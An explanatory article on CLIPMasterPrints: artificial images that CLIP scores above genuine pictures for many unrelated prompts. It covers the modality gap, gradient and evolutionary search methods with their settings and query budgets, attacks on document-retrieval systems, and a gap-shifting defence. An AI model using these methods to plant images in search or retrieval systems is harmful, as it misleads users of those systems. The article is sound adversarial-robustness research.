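# CLIPMasterPrints: single images that CLIP matches to many unrelated prompts

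## How CLIP scores an image against a text

A CLIPMasterPrint is a single artificial image that CLIP rates as a good match for many different texts, although none of them describes it. In an image search that uses CLIP, one such image can rank above the real paintings for both "The Starry Night" and "Guernica". Matthias Freiberger, Peter Kun, Anders Sundnes Løvlie and Sebastian Risi first described these images, which they also call "fooling master images", in the preprint *CLIPMasterPrints* (July 2023). Christian Igel joined them for the final version, *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in April 2024.

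Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's image encoder, a neural network, turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder, a second network, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is an embedding, which you can picture as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension per number.

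The two encoders learned together from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. A batch of N images and N captions has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors for the image and text in a correct pair point in more similar directions, and those in all other pairs point in less similar ones. This is the "contrastive" part of CLIP's name. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so every image was compared with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

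The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For an image x with embedding g(x) and a caption c with embedding f(c), the CLIP score is

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

that is, the dot product of the two lists divided by the lengths of the two arrows. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. The lengths cancel out, so only direction counts.

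Suppose that embeddings had just two numbers, with the caption "a dog" at (1, 0) and the caption "a trumpet" at (0, 1). A dog photo at (3, −4) has length 5, and its dot product with the dog caption is 3 × 1 + (−4) × 0 = 3, which gives a score of 3/5 = 0.6. The same steps for a trumpet photo at (−4, 3) and for a third image at (1, 1) fill in the rest:

| Image | Score with "a dog" | Score with "a trumpet" |
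|---|---|---|
| Dog photo (3, −4) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Trumpet photo (−4, 3) | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third image (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The third image shows neither a dog nor a trumpet, but its embedding points in a direction between those of the two captions, and it scores higher than the genuine photo on both. The formula allows this, but only experiments can show whether a real picture can have such an embedding under the real CLIP.

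### Captions competing for an image, images competing for a prompt

The rows and columns of the table correspond to two different uses of CLIP. Each row compares one image with several captions, which is how CLIP classifies images. Radford and colleagues write the name of each possible class into a caption such as "A photo of a dog" and score the image against every caption. They divide the scores by a number called the temperature, then convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. They call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes. With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

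The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, a caption that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, while adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. An image that scores equally high on ten candidate captions therefore gets a probability of 10% for each. In practice, a master image's ten scores would differ slightly and one caption would rank first, but that caption would not indicate what the image shows.

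Down a column the situation is reversed. This is retrieval: someone types a prompt, and the images in a collection compete for it. No probabilities are necessary, since the system can simply sort by score, and now the level of the score is what counts. Freiberger and colleagues define their target in just these terms. Given captions c₁ to cₙ and a genuine matching image for each, x₁ to xₙ, they look for one image with

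$$s(x_{\text{fool}}, c_k) > s(x_k, c_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

The paper's opening demonstration uses ten famous artworks. Each painting scores about 0.3 on its own title and artist and clearly less on the other nine, so CLIP classifies all ten correctly. Each of three master images scores above 0.33 on all ten titles. A search for any of the titles would therefore put a master image first, which is why the paper identifies image retrieval as the practical danger.

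CLIP's training loss runs in both directions, so the model learns to pick the right image in the batch for each caption as well as the right caption for each image. This did not prevent a single image from matching many unrelated prompts, because the images in the batch always came from the web and none had been optimised against CLIP.

### Why a good match scores about 0.3

A perfect match should score 1, but CLIP almost never gives that score. *LAION-400M* (2021), an open dataset of image-text pairs, used CLIP to filter out bad pairs, with a cutoff of 0.3 chosen by inspecting examples. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured four widely used caption datasets and found scores concentrated around 30 after division by the temperature, which is a plain cosine of 0.30. The low end is compressed too. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses the cosine to grade automatic captions, found no negative values in four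 collections, and it multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the grades more evenly between 0 and 1. Some later papers apply this factor and some do not, so a typical match is sometimes reported as 0.75 and sometimes as 0.3, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out.

Part of the reason lies in the loss. For image i, the training penalty is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

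where s with the indices i and j is the score of image i with caption j, and τ is the temperature. The fraction is the probability that softmax gives to the right caption. Nothing in it asks for a score of 1. It asks for a lead over the wrong captions, and the temperature determines how big a lead is enough.

Suppose the right caption scores 0.30 and each of the 32,767 wrong ones scores 0.10. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP's training began, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.05%, so training pushes strongly to widen the gap. But CLIP learns the temperature during training, and it fell to 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. At 0.01, the same gap gives the right caption a probability above 99.99%, so the penalty is almost zero and training barely moves the pair any closer together. The temperature therefore determines which pairs still receive a training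 signal, a property that *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) relies on when it trains a finished CLIP further.

### The modality gap

The low scores are also related to the geometry of CLIP's embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of their shared space. They took 5,000 image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset, scaled every embedding to length 1, and computed the average embedding for images and for text. The distance between the two averages was 0.82. They called this separation the modality gap (a modality is a type of data, such as image or text) and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

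The gap of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding limits how high matching pairs can score. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 × (1 − cosine). The average squared distance between matching pairs cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, which is about 0.67. Their average cosine therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. Real pairs have cosines near 0.3, so the offset between the image and text regions explains a little under half of their squared distance. The rest comes from matching embeddings that point different ways within their own regions. Freiberger and colleagues use the term "modality gap" more broadly than the people who coined it, to mean the whole failure of matching embeddings to line up.

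Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes, the first of which exists before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were pure noise. They proved that a random layer followed by the usual step of setting negative numbers to zero shrinks the angle between two vectors with high probability, so depth makes the cone narrower. The cone's direction depends on the random weights. When they initialised one model 25 times and ran the same data through it, they got 25 distinct cones. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two cones, and would even if both encoders processed photographs.

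The second cause of the gap is that training does not pull the cones together. They moved all of CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between the two averages and recomputed the loss at each step. At a temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, and closing the gap made it worse. This effect faded at higher temperatures. In a toy simulation with six pairs, it appeared only if some images lay closer to another image's caption than to their own. A low temperature penalizes such mismatches heavily, which may explain the effect. They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch on COCO. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where they had first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. Training evidently produces a gap by itself, and the random initialization makes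 it larger.

Later work supports the second half of this account more than the first. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still existed at the end of training in a simulation without the separate cones or the mismatched pairs, and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other causes proposed by other groups, including too little training and information bias in the training data. Researchers agree that the gap exists but still dispute its cause. In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) found a clear separation in two newer models of the same family, SigLIP and LLM2CLIP.

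Liang and colleagues declined to say whether the gap is a defect, and their results were mixed. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of face photos to which CLIP attached an offensive label, for every racial group they tested, and barely lowered accuracy. On satellite images, a smaller gap worked better, raising accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Role and colleagues call the gap detrimental to retrieval. Their main evidence comes from collections that mix images and texts, where a text query brings up texts first and an image query brings up images first. Searches that return only pictures don't have that problem, but they may be vulnerable to master images, which Freiberger's group suspects the gap makes possible.

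### Fooling images and master fingerprints

The idea builds on two older results. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested ordinary image classifiers, including one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photos. They started from random patterns, mutated them, and kept the ones the network classified most confidently. This produced abstract textures that people could not recognise but the network labelled as a particular object with 99.99% confidence. They also produced such images by following the network's gradient, the direction of change in the pixels that raises the confidence fastest.

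To explain why their images fooled classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues mainly hypothesized that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photos of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside the region but far from any photo still gets a confident label. Freiberger's group builds on this idea of unexplored regions outside the natural images. Nguyen and colleagues also mentioned that an attacker might exploit image-search rankings. But each of their images fooled the network about only one class, almost inevitably, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 and more confidence in one class means less in the others. Raw cosine scores have no fixed total, so a high score for one text doesn't force down the scores for others.

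The idea of one item that matches many targets comes from work on fingerprints. Small phone sensors read only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if any one of them matches. Aditi Roy and colleagues had shown that some prints, which they named MasterPrints, match a surprising number of people on such a system. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) produced complete synthetic images of such prints. The tests used a commercial matcher set to a false match rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly accepted one in a thousand pairs of prints from different fingers. With twelve partial prints stored per person, and if the twelve comparisons are independent, a random stranger's print should match about 1.2% of people. A single synthetic print matched 22.5% of the people in the test set, and 76.67% at the laxer setting of 1%.

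To find such images, Bontrager and colleagues trained a network to generate fingerprints from a list of 100 numbers, then used an evolutionary algorithm to vary those numbers and favour the versions that matched the most people. This procedure, called latent variable evolution, needs only the matcher's output. Freiberger's group adapted it as one of three ways to search for master images. They had to change the target because a master image in a picture search must outscore the genuine pictures for every prompt it is meant to capture, whereas a fingerprint only has to clear a fixed threshold.

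## Searching for one image that fits many prompts

Freiberger and colleagues condensed their target into one number for an optimiser to push down. For an image x and a set C of targeted captions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

that is, the image's lowest CLIP score on any targeted caption, with a minus sign because optimisers conventionally minimise.

Suppose the genuine photo for each of three captions scores 0.30. One candidate image scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.11 on the captions, which averages 0.32. Another scores 0.31 on all three. Ranking by average picks the first candidate, even though it scores below the genuine photo on the third caption. Ranking by minimum score picks the second (0.31 against 0.11), which scores above the genuine photo on all three captions. Freiberger's group chose the minimum to avoid getting stuck on an image that fits a few captions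 very well and the rest badly.

The loss doesn't use the genuine pictures, so an attacker needs a list of captions but no access to the image collection. The drawback is that the loss gives no extra weight to captions whose genuine picture scores high. If the attacker's image scores 0.32 on a caption, that score counts the same whether the genuine picture scores 0.27 or 0.33.

### Following the gradient

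Two of the three searches follow the gradient of the loss. Computing it means working backwards through the image encoder, so these searches need the model's weights. At any moment the loss depends only on the caption with the lowest score, c_min, and so does its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) = -\nabla_x\, s(x, c_{\min})$$

Each step therefore tries to raise only the score of the worst-matched prompt. If three prompts score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.28, the search works on the first until its score passes the second's, then switches to the second. A step can lower the other scores, but if one of them becomes the lowest, the next step works on that one. If the search goes well, the scores should end up close together.

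The stochastic gradient descent (SGD) search starts from an image of random pixels and takes 1,000 steps. It can change the pixels freely, and people see nothing recognisable in the result.

The PGD search (projected gradient descent) also takes 1,000 steps but starts from an existing picture and stays close to it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x^{t}))\big)$$

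The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. The limit was 15 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value that starts at 100 can end between 85 and 115. The results still look like natural images but have visible artefacts. Freiberger and colleagues allowed larger changes than most attacks of this type do because the search failed when the limit was too small.

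### Evolving an image from scores alone

The third search, LVE (latent variable evolution), doesn't need the weights. It uses the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, which draws a batch of random candidates around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the candidates that score best. CMA-ES also learns which directions of change tend to help by tracking how every pair of variables varies together. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, which would make about 57 billion pairs.

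Freiberger's group therefore searched the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn an image into a short code and the code back into an image. They used only the decoder from the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A code has four numbers for each 8 × 8 block of pixels, or 42 × 42 × 4 = 7,056 numbers in total. In each round, CMA-ES proposes a batch of codes, the decoder turns them into images, and CLIP scores each image against every prompt. CMA-ES then receives the lowest score for each image.

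The number of candidates per round follows a rule of thumb, 4 + 3 ln(d) for d variables. With 7,056 variables this gives about 31, and the search on artwork titles ran for 18,000 rounds, so CLIP scored roughly 560,000 images. The ImageNet search used a version of CLIP that takes smaller images. Its codes had 3,136 numbers, which gives about 28 candidates per round. Over 50,000 rounds, CLIP scored about 1.4 million images against 25 prompts each, for a total of 35 million scores.

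Freiberger and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still needs numerical similarity scores, which a search engine that only displays its results in order doesn't provide. Making a million queries could also be expensive or attract attention. Fewer queries may not be enough. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) gave a different score-based search up to 100,000 queries, and its images came first for only 0.7% to 5% of captions on average, depending on the model.

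### Ten artworks and 25 ImageNet classes

The first test used the ten artwork titles as prompts. For the second, Freiberger and colleagues picked 25 ImageNet classes and measured the percentage of outperformed images (POI), which is the share of real photos of those classes that score lower on their own class label than the master image does. They also computed the POI for the other 975 classes, which the searches had not targeted.

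| Image | Scores on the ten artwork titles | POI, 25 targeted classes | POI, 975 untargeted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine paintings, each on its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | – | – |
| SGD | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| PGD | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| LVE | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |

The SGD image scores at least 0.2 higher than every painting. Its ten scores lie within 0.01 of each other, as expected when every step aims to raise the lowest score. An ordinary noise image scored only 0.12 to 0.18 on the same titles, so random pixels alone don't have this effect.

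The LVE image only just succeeds. According to the paper's text, all of the image's scores are above 0.33, but the published score table shows 0.32 for Klimt's "The Kiss", which still beats the real painting's 0.28. On "Las Meninas", the master image and the painting tie at 0.33 when rounded to two decimals. The real "Las Meninas" has the highest score of the ten paintings, and the loss function did not push the search to score higher on that title than on the others.

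On ImageNet the differences between the methods are small. The 25 classes have 50 validation photos each, or 1,250 in total. Only one of these photos scored higher than the SGD image, while three scored higher than the PGD image and 26 scored higher than the LVE image. In the 2023 version of the paper, the photos that scored higher than the evolved image came from only five classes, including indigo bunting and rhinoceros beetle.

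LVE has no gradient, and it can only produce images that the decoder can produce. The 2023 version helps separate the effects of these two disadvantages, because its gradient search changed the autoencoder's codes instead of the pixels. That search reached a POI of 91.36%, while evolution in the same space reached 97.90%. The two took about the same time (7 hours 9 minutes and 7 hours 26 minutes), but the gradient search needed 42 GiB of video memory and evolution needed 25 GiB. So the gradient didn't help inside the restricted space, whereas gradient descent on the pixels later reached 99.92%. This suggests that the restricted space limits LVE, and not only the missing gradient. The evidence is weak, because the two versions used different settings for their gradient searches, and the 2023 comparison used default settings that may have suited evolution better.

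### Prompts that the search never saw

A POI of 87% on untargeted classes is high for an image not optimised for them. In a class with 50 photos, though, an average of about six would rank above the SGD image, and about 13 above the LVE image. The master image would often appear among the first results for prompts for these classes, but would rank first for only some of them.

In the 2023 version, the evolved image scored about 0.30 on its targeted labels and averaged about 0.27 on the others, with most scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the effect spreads to prompts similar in meaning to the targeted ones. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of categories, so many targeted and untargeted classes share a parent such as "animal" or "household appliance". In the final version, Freiberger and colleagues add a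 test with four WordNet nouns and again conclude that an image optimised for a few captions can match many related ones.

Fort had noticed something similar in January 2021, a week after CLIP's release, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. Fort used ordinary adversarial images, which are photos changed slightly so that a model assigns them a particular wrong class. An aeroplane image altered so that CLIP would label it "frog" was also labelled "toad" when Fort replaced the class names with near-synonyms. Another image, altered towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though such descriptions worked much less reliably. The post gives examples rather than success rates. Fort took this as support for the view that the altered image resembles the whole concept to CLIP and doesn't just exploit a quirk of one label.

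Relatedness may not fully explain master images, however. The artwork test included one prompt that the searches didn't target, "Random noise image", which has little to do with the titles of paintings. The ten paintings scored 0.12 to 0.18 on it, while the master images scored 0.22 (PGD), 0.24 (SGD) and 0.27 (LVE). The SGD image looks like noise, which could explain its score, but the PGD image looks like a natural picture. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that part of the effect extends to text in general.

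### From 25 classes to 1,000

The 2023 version went up to 100 targeted classes. The evolved image's average score dropped slightly at 50 classes and then stayed roughly level. For the final version, Freiberger and colleagues used PGD to make images for 25, 50, 75, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 classes. They made ten images for each number of classes, each with a different starting point and class order.

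Scores fell as the number of classes grew, but the images made to match all 1,000 classes still scored as well as or better than most genuine photos. Beyond a few hundred classes, a master image no longer outscores every photo of its targeted classes, so it would not rank first for many prompts but would still rank above much of the collection.

Each search had only 1,000 steps, and each step followed a single prompt, so a search with 1,000 targets averaged one step per prompt. The searches could hardly have worked unless a step towards one caption also helped many others, which fits the spread to untargeted classes. Some of the decline may come from the short search, so a longer one might do better.

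### Other models

The main experiments used two versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Freiberger and colleagues also tested CLIP-RN50x64, whose image encoder is a ResNet, and two later models from other groups, BLIP and SigLIP. They report that BLIP and SigLIP are vulnerable too. SigLIP's training loss scores each image-text pair separately, without the softmax that CLIP uses to compare captions with each other, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on that softmax.

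Some newer retrieval models resist such attacks much better. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that search scanned document pages and pass the best match to a language model, which answers the user's question. They compared CLIP with two models built for this kind of search, GME and ColPali. ColPali scores a page by matching individual parts of the query and the page instead of comparing one vector for each. The attack used a gradient search that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, about half the limit Freiberger's group used. The table shows how often the altered page was the top result for the targeted queries.

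| Queries the image should capture | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Five related ones | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| All | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover three language models, which the same image also had to manipulate. For the last row, Shereen and colleagues optimised the image on 80% of the queries, and it captured queries among the 20% they held out for testing. The attack on CLIP worked better in that row than with five queries, perhaps because the narrower attacks also had to keep the image from matching any other query.

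ColPali and GME can still be manipulated, since an image could often capture a single query. The attack failed on them when one image had to capture every query, which is what defines a master image. CLIP was also an easy target here, since it hadn't been trained to search documents. Before the attack, it ranked a relevant page first for only 21% of queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. The zeros come from an attack of 250 steps with a tight pixel limit, and a stronger one might do better.

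### Replacing the minimum with an average

The attack on document searches added up the similarity scores instead of taking the lowest, and it still captured nearly every query with CLIP. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, also use an average, but they add a penalty for uneven scores. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x, c_i) \;+\; \alpha\,\text{Var}\big(s(x, c_1), \ldots, s(x, c_N)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}$$

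The first part is the negative of the average score over the N prompts. The second is the variance of the scores, and the third penalises pixel values outside a chosen range. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts.

In the earlier three-caption example, the uneven candidate (0.45, 0.40 and 0.11) has a variance of about 0.0225, and the even one (0.31 three times) has zero variance. The uneven candidate's average is only 0.01 higher, so the even one wins once α is greater than about 0.44. Unlike the minimum, this loss uses every prompt's score at every step, but it guards against a neglected prompt only if α is large enough.

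Chen's group started from a picture of sunflowers and used the same ten artwork prompts and the same version of CLIP as Freiberger's group. Their image scored about 0.66 on average, with a top score of 0.709 for the "Mona Lisa". They report an average improvement of 42.7% on these prompts but don't name the baseline. By the scores Freiberger's group published, 0.66 is about 42% above the PGD image and about 22% above the higher-scoring SGD image.

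It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the new loss, because Chen and colleagues also changed the starting image and the step size, and ran the search for up to 50,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for SGD. They report that their method also beat SGD when both ran for 1,000 steps, so the longer search can't be the only reason for the gain.

Their claim that the image keeps its visual quality has less support, because they judged clarity by eye without measuring it numerically. The image they considered clearest averaged only 0.32, about the same as a genuine painting. They describe the one that scored 0.66 as almost as clear. It was made with a penalty that limits pixel values to between 0 and 1. On the common scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, every ordinary picture meets that limit, even one of pure noise. The penalty therefore does nothing to keep the result close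 to the sunflowers, whereas PGD's limit of 15 keeps every pixel value close to the original.

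## Does the gap between image and text embeddings explain it?

Freiberger and colleagues note that even a photo with a good caption scores only about 0.3 to 0.35, and they take this as a limit on how closely CLIP can align natural images with text. An artificial image whose embedding lies outside the region that natural images occupy could escape this limit and be closer to all the captions than any genuine picture is to its own. They call such an image off-manifold, where the manifold is the set of natural images.

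CLIPMasterPrints attributes its images' high scores to the modality gap, but the strength of that claim depends on what "modality gap" means. The paper uses the term broadly, to mean that the embeddings of matching images and texts don't line up. In that sense the claim is nearly true by definition, because if genuine pairs had the maximum score of 1, no other image could beat them. A narrower claim is that the offset between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy makes master images possible. Experiments can test this claim, because it predicts that moving the two regions together will weaken the attack.

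### How far master images stray from natural ones

The PGD image looks much like the photo it started from, but the cosine between their embeddings is only 0.29. The embedding moved a long way, but it may still be in the region of natural images. In ImageBind, a related model that embeds six types of data in one space, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.292 between one image and the others. If CLIP's images are similarly spread out, the PGD image is about as far from its starting photo as another photo would be. Its scores are stronger evidence that it left the natural region, because they are well above those of every real painting.

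The PGD search worked poorly when pixel values could change by at most 10, as you'd expect if the embedding has to move unusually far. But that threshold doesn't hold for every attack, since the attack on document searches captured nearly every query with CLIP when pixel changes were limited to 8.

Freiberger's group also made occlusion maps by blurring a square of 75 × 75 pixels, moving it across the image two pixels at a time, and recording how each score changed. Blurring any part of a master image lowered its scores on the targeted titles by 0.1 to 0.2. For genuine paintings, the changes were smaller and depended on which part was blurred. In "Girl with a Pearl Earring", for example, blurring the face changed the score more than blurring the earring. So every part of a master image contributes to every prompt, rather than each prompt matching a separate patch.

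CLIPMasterPrints argues that CLIP learned to tolerate blur in natural images because it saw so many of them, and that this tolerance doesn't extend to other kinds of image. This fits the off-manifold hypothesis, but an image tuned pixel by pixel would probably be fragile wherever its embedding lay.

### One direction close to many texts

Low scores for genuine pairs are not enough. There must also be a direction that is close to many texts at once, which depends on how similar the texts are to each other. Suppose n text embeddings have length 1 and every two of them have the same cosine c. Add them all up. The dot product of the sum with any one text is 1 + (n − 1)c: 1 from the text itself and c from each of the others. The squared length of the sum is n times that number. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the score of this direction on every text:

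$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

No direction can score higher on all of them, because a direction's average score can't exceed the length of the average text vector, which equals this number.

| Number of texts | Best score if c = 0 | Best score if c = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

If the text embeddings were all at right angles to each other (c = 0), a master image could score just above 0.3 on ten prompts at once, but not on 25. If the texts are modestly similar to each other, the highest score an image can reach on all of them never falls below the square root of c, however many texts there are.

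The 0.219 is the average cosine that Zhang and colleagues measured between captions in ImageBind. The average of their text embeddings had a cosine of 0.454 with the individual texts, close to the 0.47 that the formula gives. Images and their true captions averaged only 0.311. When they optimised an image towards the text average, it reached 0.392, below the ceiling but above the true pairs.

Chen and colleagues maximise the average score over the prompts, which also moves their image towards the average text. By the formula, their image can average about 0.66 on the ten artwork titles only if the titles have an average cosine of at least 0.37 with each other in CLIP. The titles are therefore more tightly grouped than ImageBind's captions, perhaps because each one names a painting and its painter.

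Whether the attack succeeds also depends on how high the genuine results score. Unrelated images in ImageBind are even more similar to each other than captions are, so there must also be a direction close to many images. Yet searches that use an image as the query resist the attack better. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is because embeddings cluster by modality, which puts a genuine result much closer to the query when both are images and makes it harder to beat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modality, because their image queries were all photos of birds.

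The same geometry offers a simpler reason for the spread to prompts that the search didn't target, which Freiberger and colleagues attribute to related meaning. Take an extra text that is no more similar to the n targeted texts than they are to each other. The ideal master image's score on it, as a fraction of its score on the targeted texts, is

$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

For 25 texts and c = 0.219, this is 88%. The evolved image in the 2023 version of the paper reached 90% (0.27 against 0.30). The general similarity between texts could explain that result even if the classes are not especially related. The agreement is rough evidence, because the value of c comes from a different model and from captions, not class names.

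Related meaning still seems to matter. The same formula gives 74% for ten texts, but the SGD image scored only about 44% as high on "Random noise image" as on the artwork titles.

### Moving images and texts together

To test the role of the gap, Freiberger's group used the shift with which Liang and colleagues had studied it:

$$\Delta = \bar{x} - \bar{y}, \qquad x' = x - \lambda\Delta, \qquad y' = y + \lambda\Delta$$

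Here x is an image embedding, y is a text embedding, and the bars mark the averages, computed from ImageNet's training photos and class labels. (This is the formula from the 2023 version of the paper. The final version swaps letters.) The image and text embeddings each move by λΔ, so the gap shrinks to 1 − 2λ times its old size. The researchers chose λ = 0.25, which halves the gap, to preserve CLIP's accuracy as far as possible. Closing the gap would take λ = 0.5.

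The table shows the POI (the share of genuine photos outscored) for the 25 targeted classes.

| Search | Original image, ordinary CLIP | Original image, shifted CLIP | New image made for shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| LVE | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The shift makes existing master images almost ineffective. An attacker who searches again on the shifted model finds much more effective ones, but even the new SGD image would rank below about 18 of the 50 photos in an average class.

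How much protection remains depends on the search. In the 2023 version, the gradient search through the autoencoder reached 34.33% on the shifted model, while the later search on the pixels reached 63.2%. A longer search might go higher. The 2023 version also reports results for the new images on ordinary CLIP, where the evolved image reached 48.49%, more than the 38.64% it reached on the shifted model it was made for.

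A hypothetical example shows how the shift could have this effect. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, every genuine image embedding begins with the coordinates (0.7, 0), and every text embedding begins with (0, 0.7). The remaining coordinates represent the content and add 0.3 to the dot product of a true pair, so a true pair scores 0.30. An image embedding of (0, 1) followed by zeros points in the direction of the average text embedding and scores 0.70 with every prompt.

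Now Δ is (0.7, −0.7). With λ = 0.25, the genuine image moves to (0.525, 0.175) and the text to (0.175, 0.525), which raises the dot product of a true pair to 0.484. The shift also shortens both vectors to about 0.903, so the cosine is 0.484 / 0.903², or 0.59. The same steps give the other scores:

| Setting | True pair | Ideal master image |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| λ = 0.25, old master image | 0.59 | 0.55 |
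| λ = 0.25, new master image | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.5, new master image | 0.72 | 0.57 |

As in the experiment, halving the gap stops the original master image from working, but a new one still scores about as high as the genuine pictures. When the gap is closed completely, the genuine pictures score clearly higher. The example favors the attacker, because a real search may not find an image whose embedding points in the ideal direction.

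### What the shift does to a ranking

Multiplying out the shifted dot product gives

$$x' \cdot y' = x \cdot y + \lambda\, x \cdot \Delta - \lambda\, y \cdot \Delta - \lambda^2 \|\Delta\|^2$$

When images are compared for one prompt, only the first two terms differ between them. The second term, λx · Δ, raises the score of images that lie on the image side of the space, whatever the prompt. In the example, it adds about 0.12 to the score of a genuine image and subtracts about 0.18 from that of the old master image. The shift therefore acts partly as a filter against images whose embeddings resemble text embeddings.

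This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Freiberger and colleagues draw. Master images made for ordinary CLIP probably owe much of their advantage to their position along the gap, but a CLIP trained without a gap might still have master images of its own. The authors argue that the result strongly supports their hypothesis because nobody designed the shift as a defence. This argument is weak because the designers' intentions have no bearing on why the shift works. Moving the embeddings by the same distance in other directions and searching again would be more informative. The authors also took the averages from ImageNet, the collection on which they tested the master images, so the shift might work less well for other pictures and prompts.

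The paper gives no accuracy figure for the shifted model, but a later paper, *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026), applied the same shift to CLIP on ten classification datasets. Small shifts raised accuracy and larger ones lowered it. At λ = 0.5, the version of CLIP that Freiberger's group used for ImageNet lost 10.5 percentage points of accuracy on average and 22.0 on ImageNet. Closing the gap this way therefore lowers accuracy too much for classification, even though it defeats the ideal master image in the example.

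That loss occurs because some class names match too many images, much as a CLIPMasterPrint matches too many prompts. When captions compete for one image, the term −λy · Δ raises the scores of these class names on every image, so CLIP picks them when another class is correct. In a smaller version of CLIP, under the most damaging shift, on average 67.2% of the predictions that changed from right to wrong went to five class names per dataset. Subtracting the term from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy in most cases. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification and note that reducing the gap may help retrieval.

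Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, offer a way to move images along Δ without disrupting their ranking. If Δ is at right angles to every difference between two genuine images, all genuine images have the same position along Δ. Moving them all along it by the same amount changes their squared distances to a query equally, so their ranking stays the same. CLIP's gap doesn't quite meet this condition, so they first remove the part of Δ that lies along the main directions in which the items to be ranked vary.

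They also prove that, under the same condition, moving one modality towards the other makes results more stable against random noise in the embeddings. Noise in two caption embeddings tilts the boundary between them. The tilt shifts the boundary more at greater distances, so images farther away are more likely to end up on the wrong side. In their experiments, closing the gap made results more stable against Gaussian noise, rounding of the embeddings and rephrased texts, without changing accuracy on the undisturbed data.

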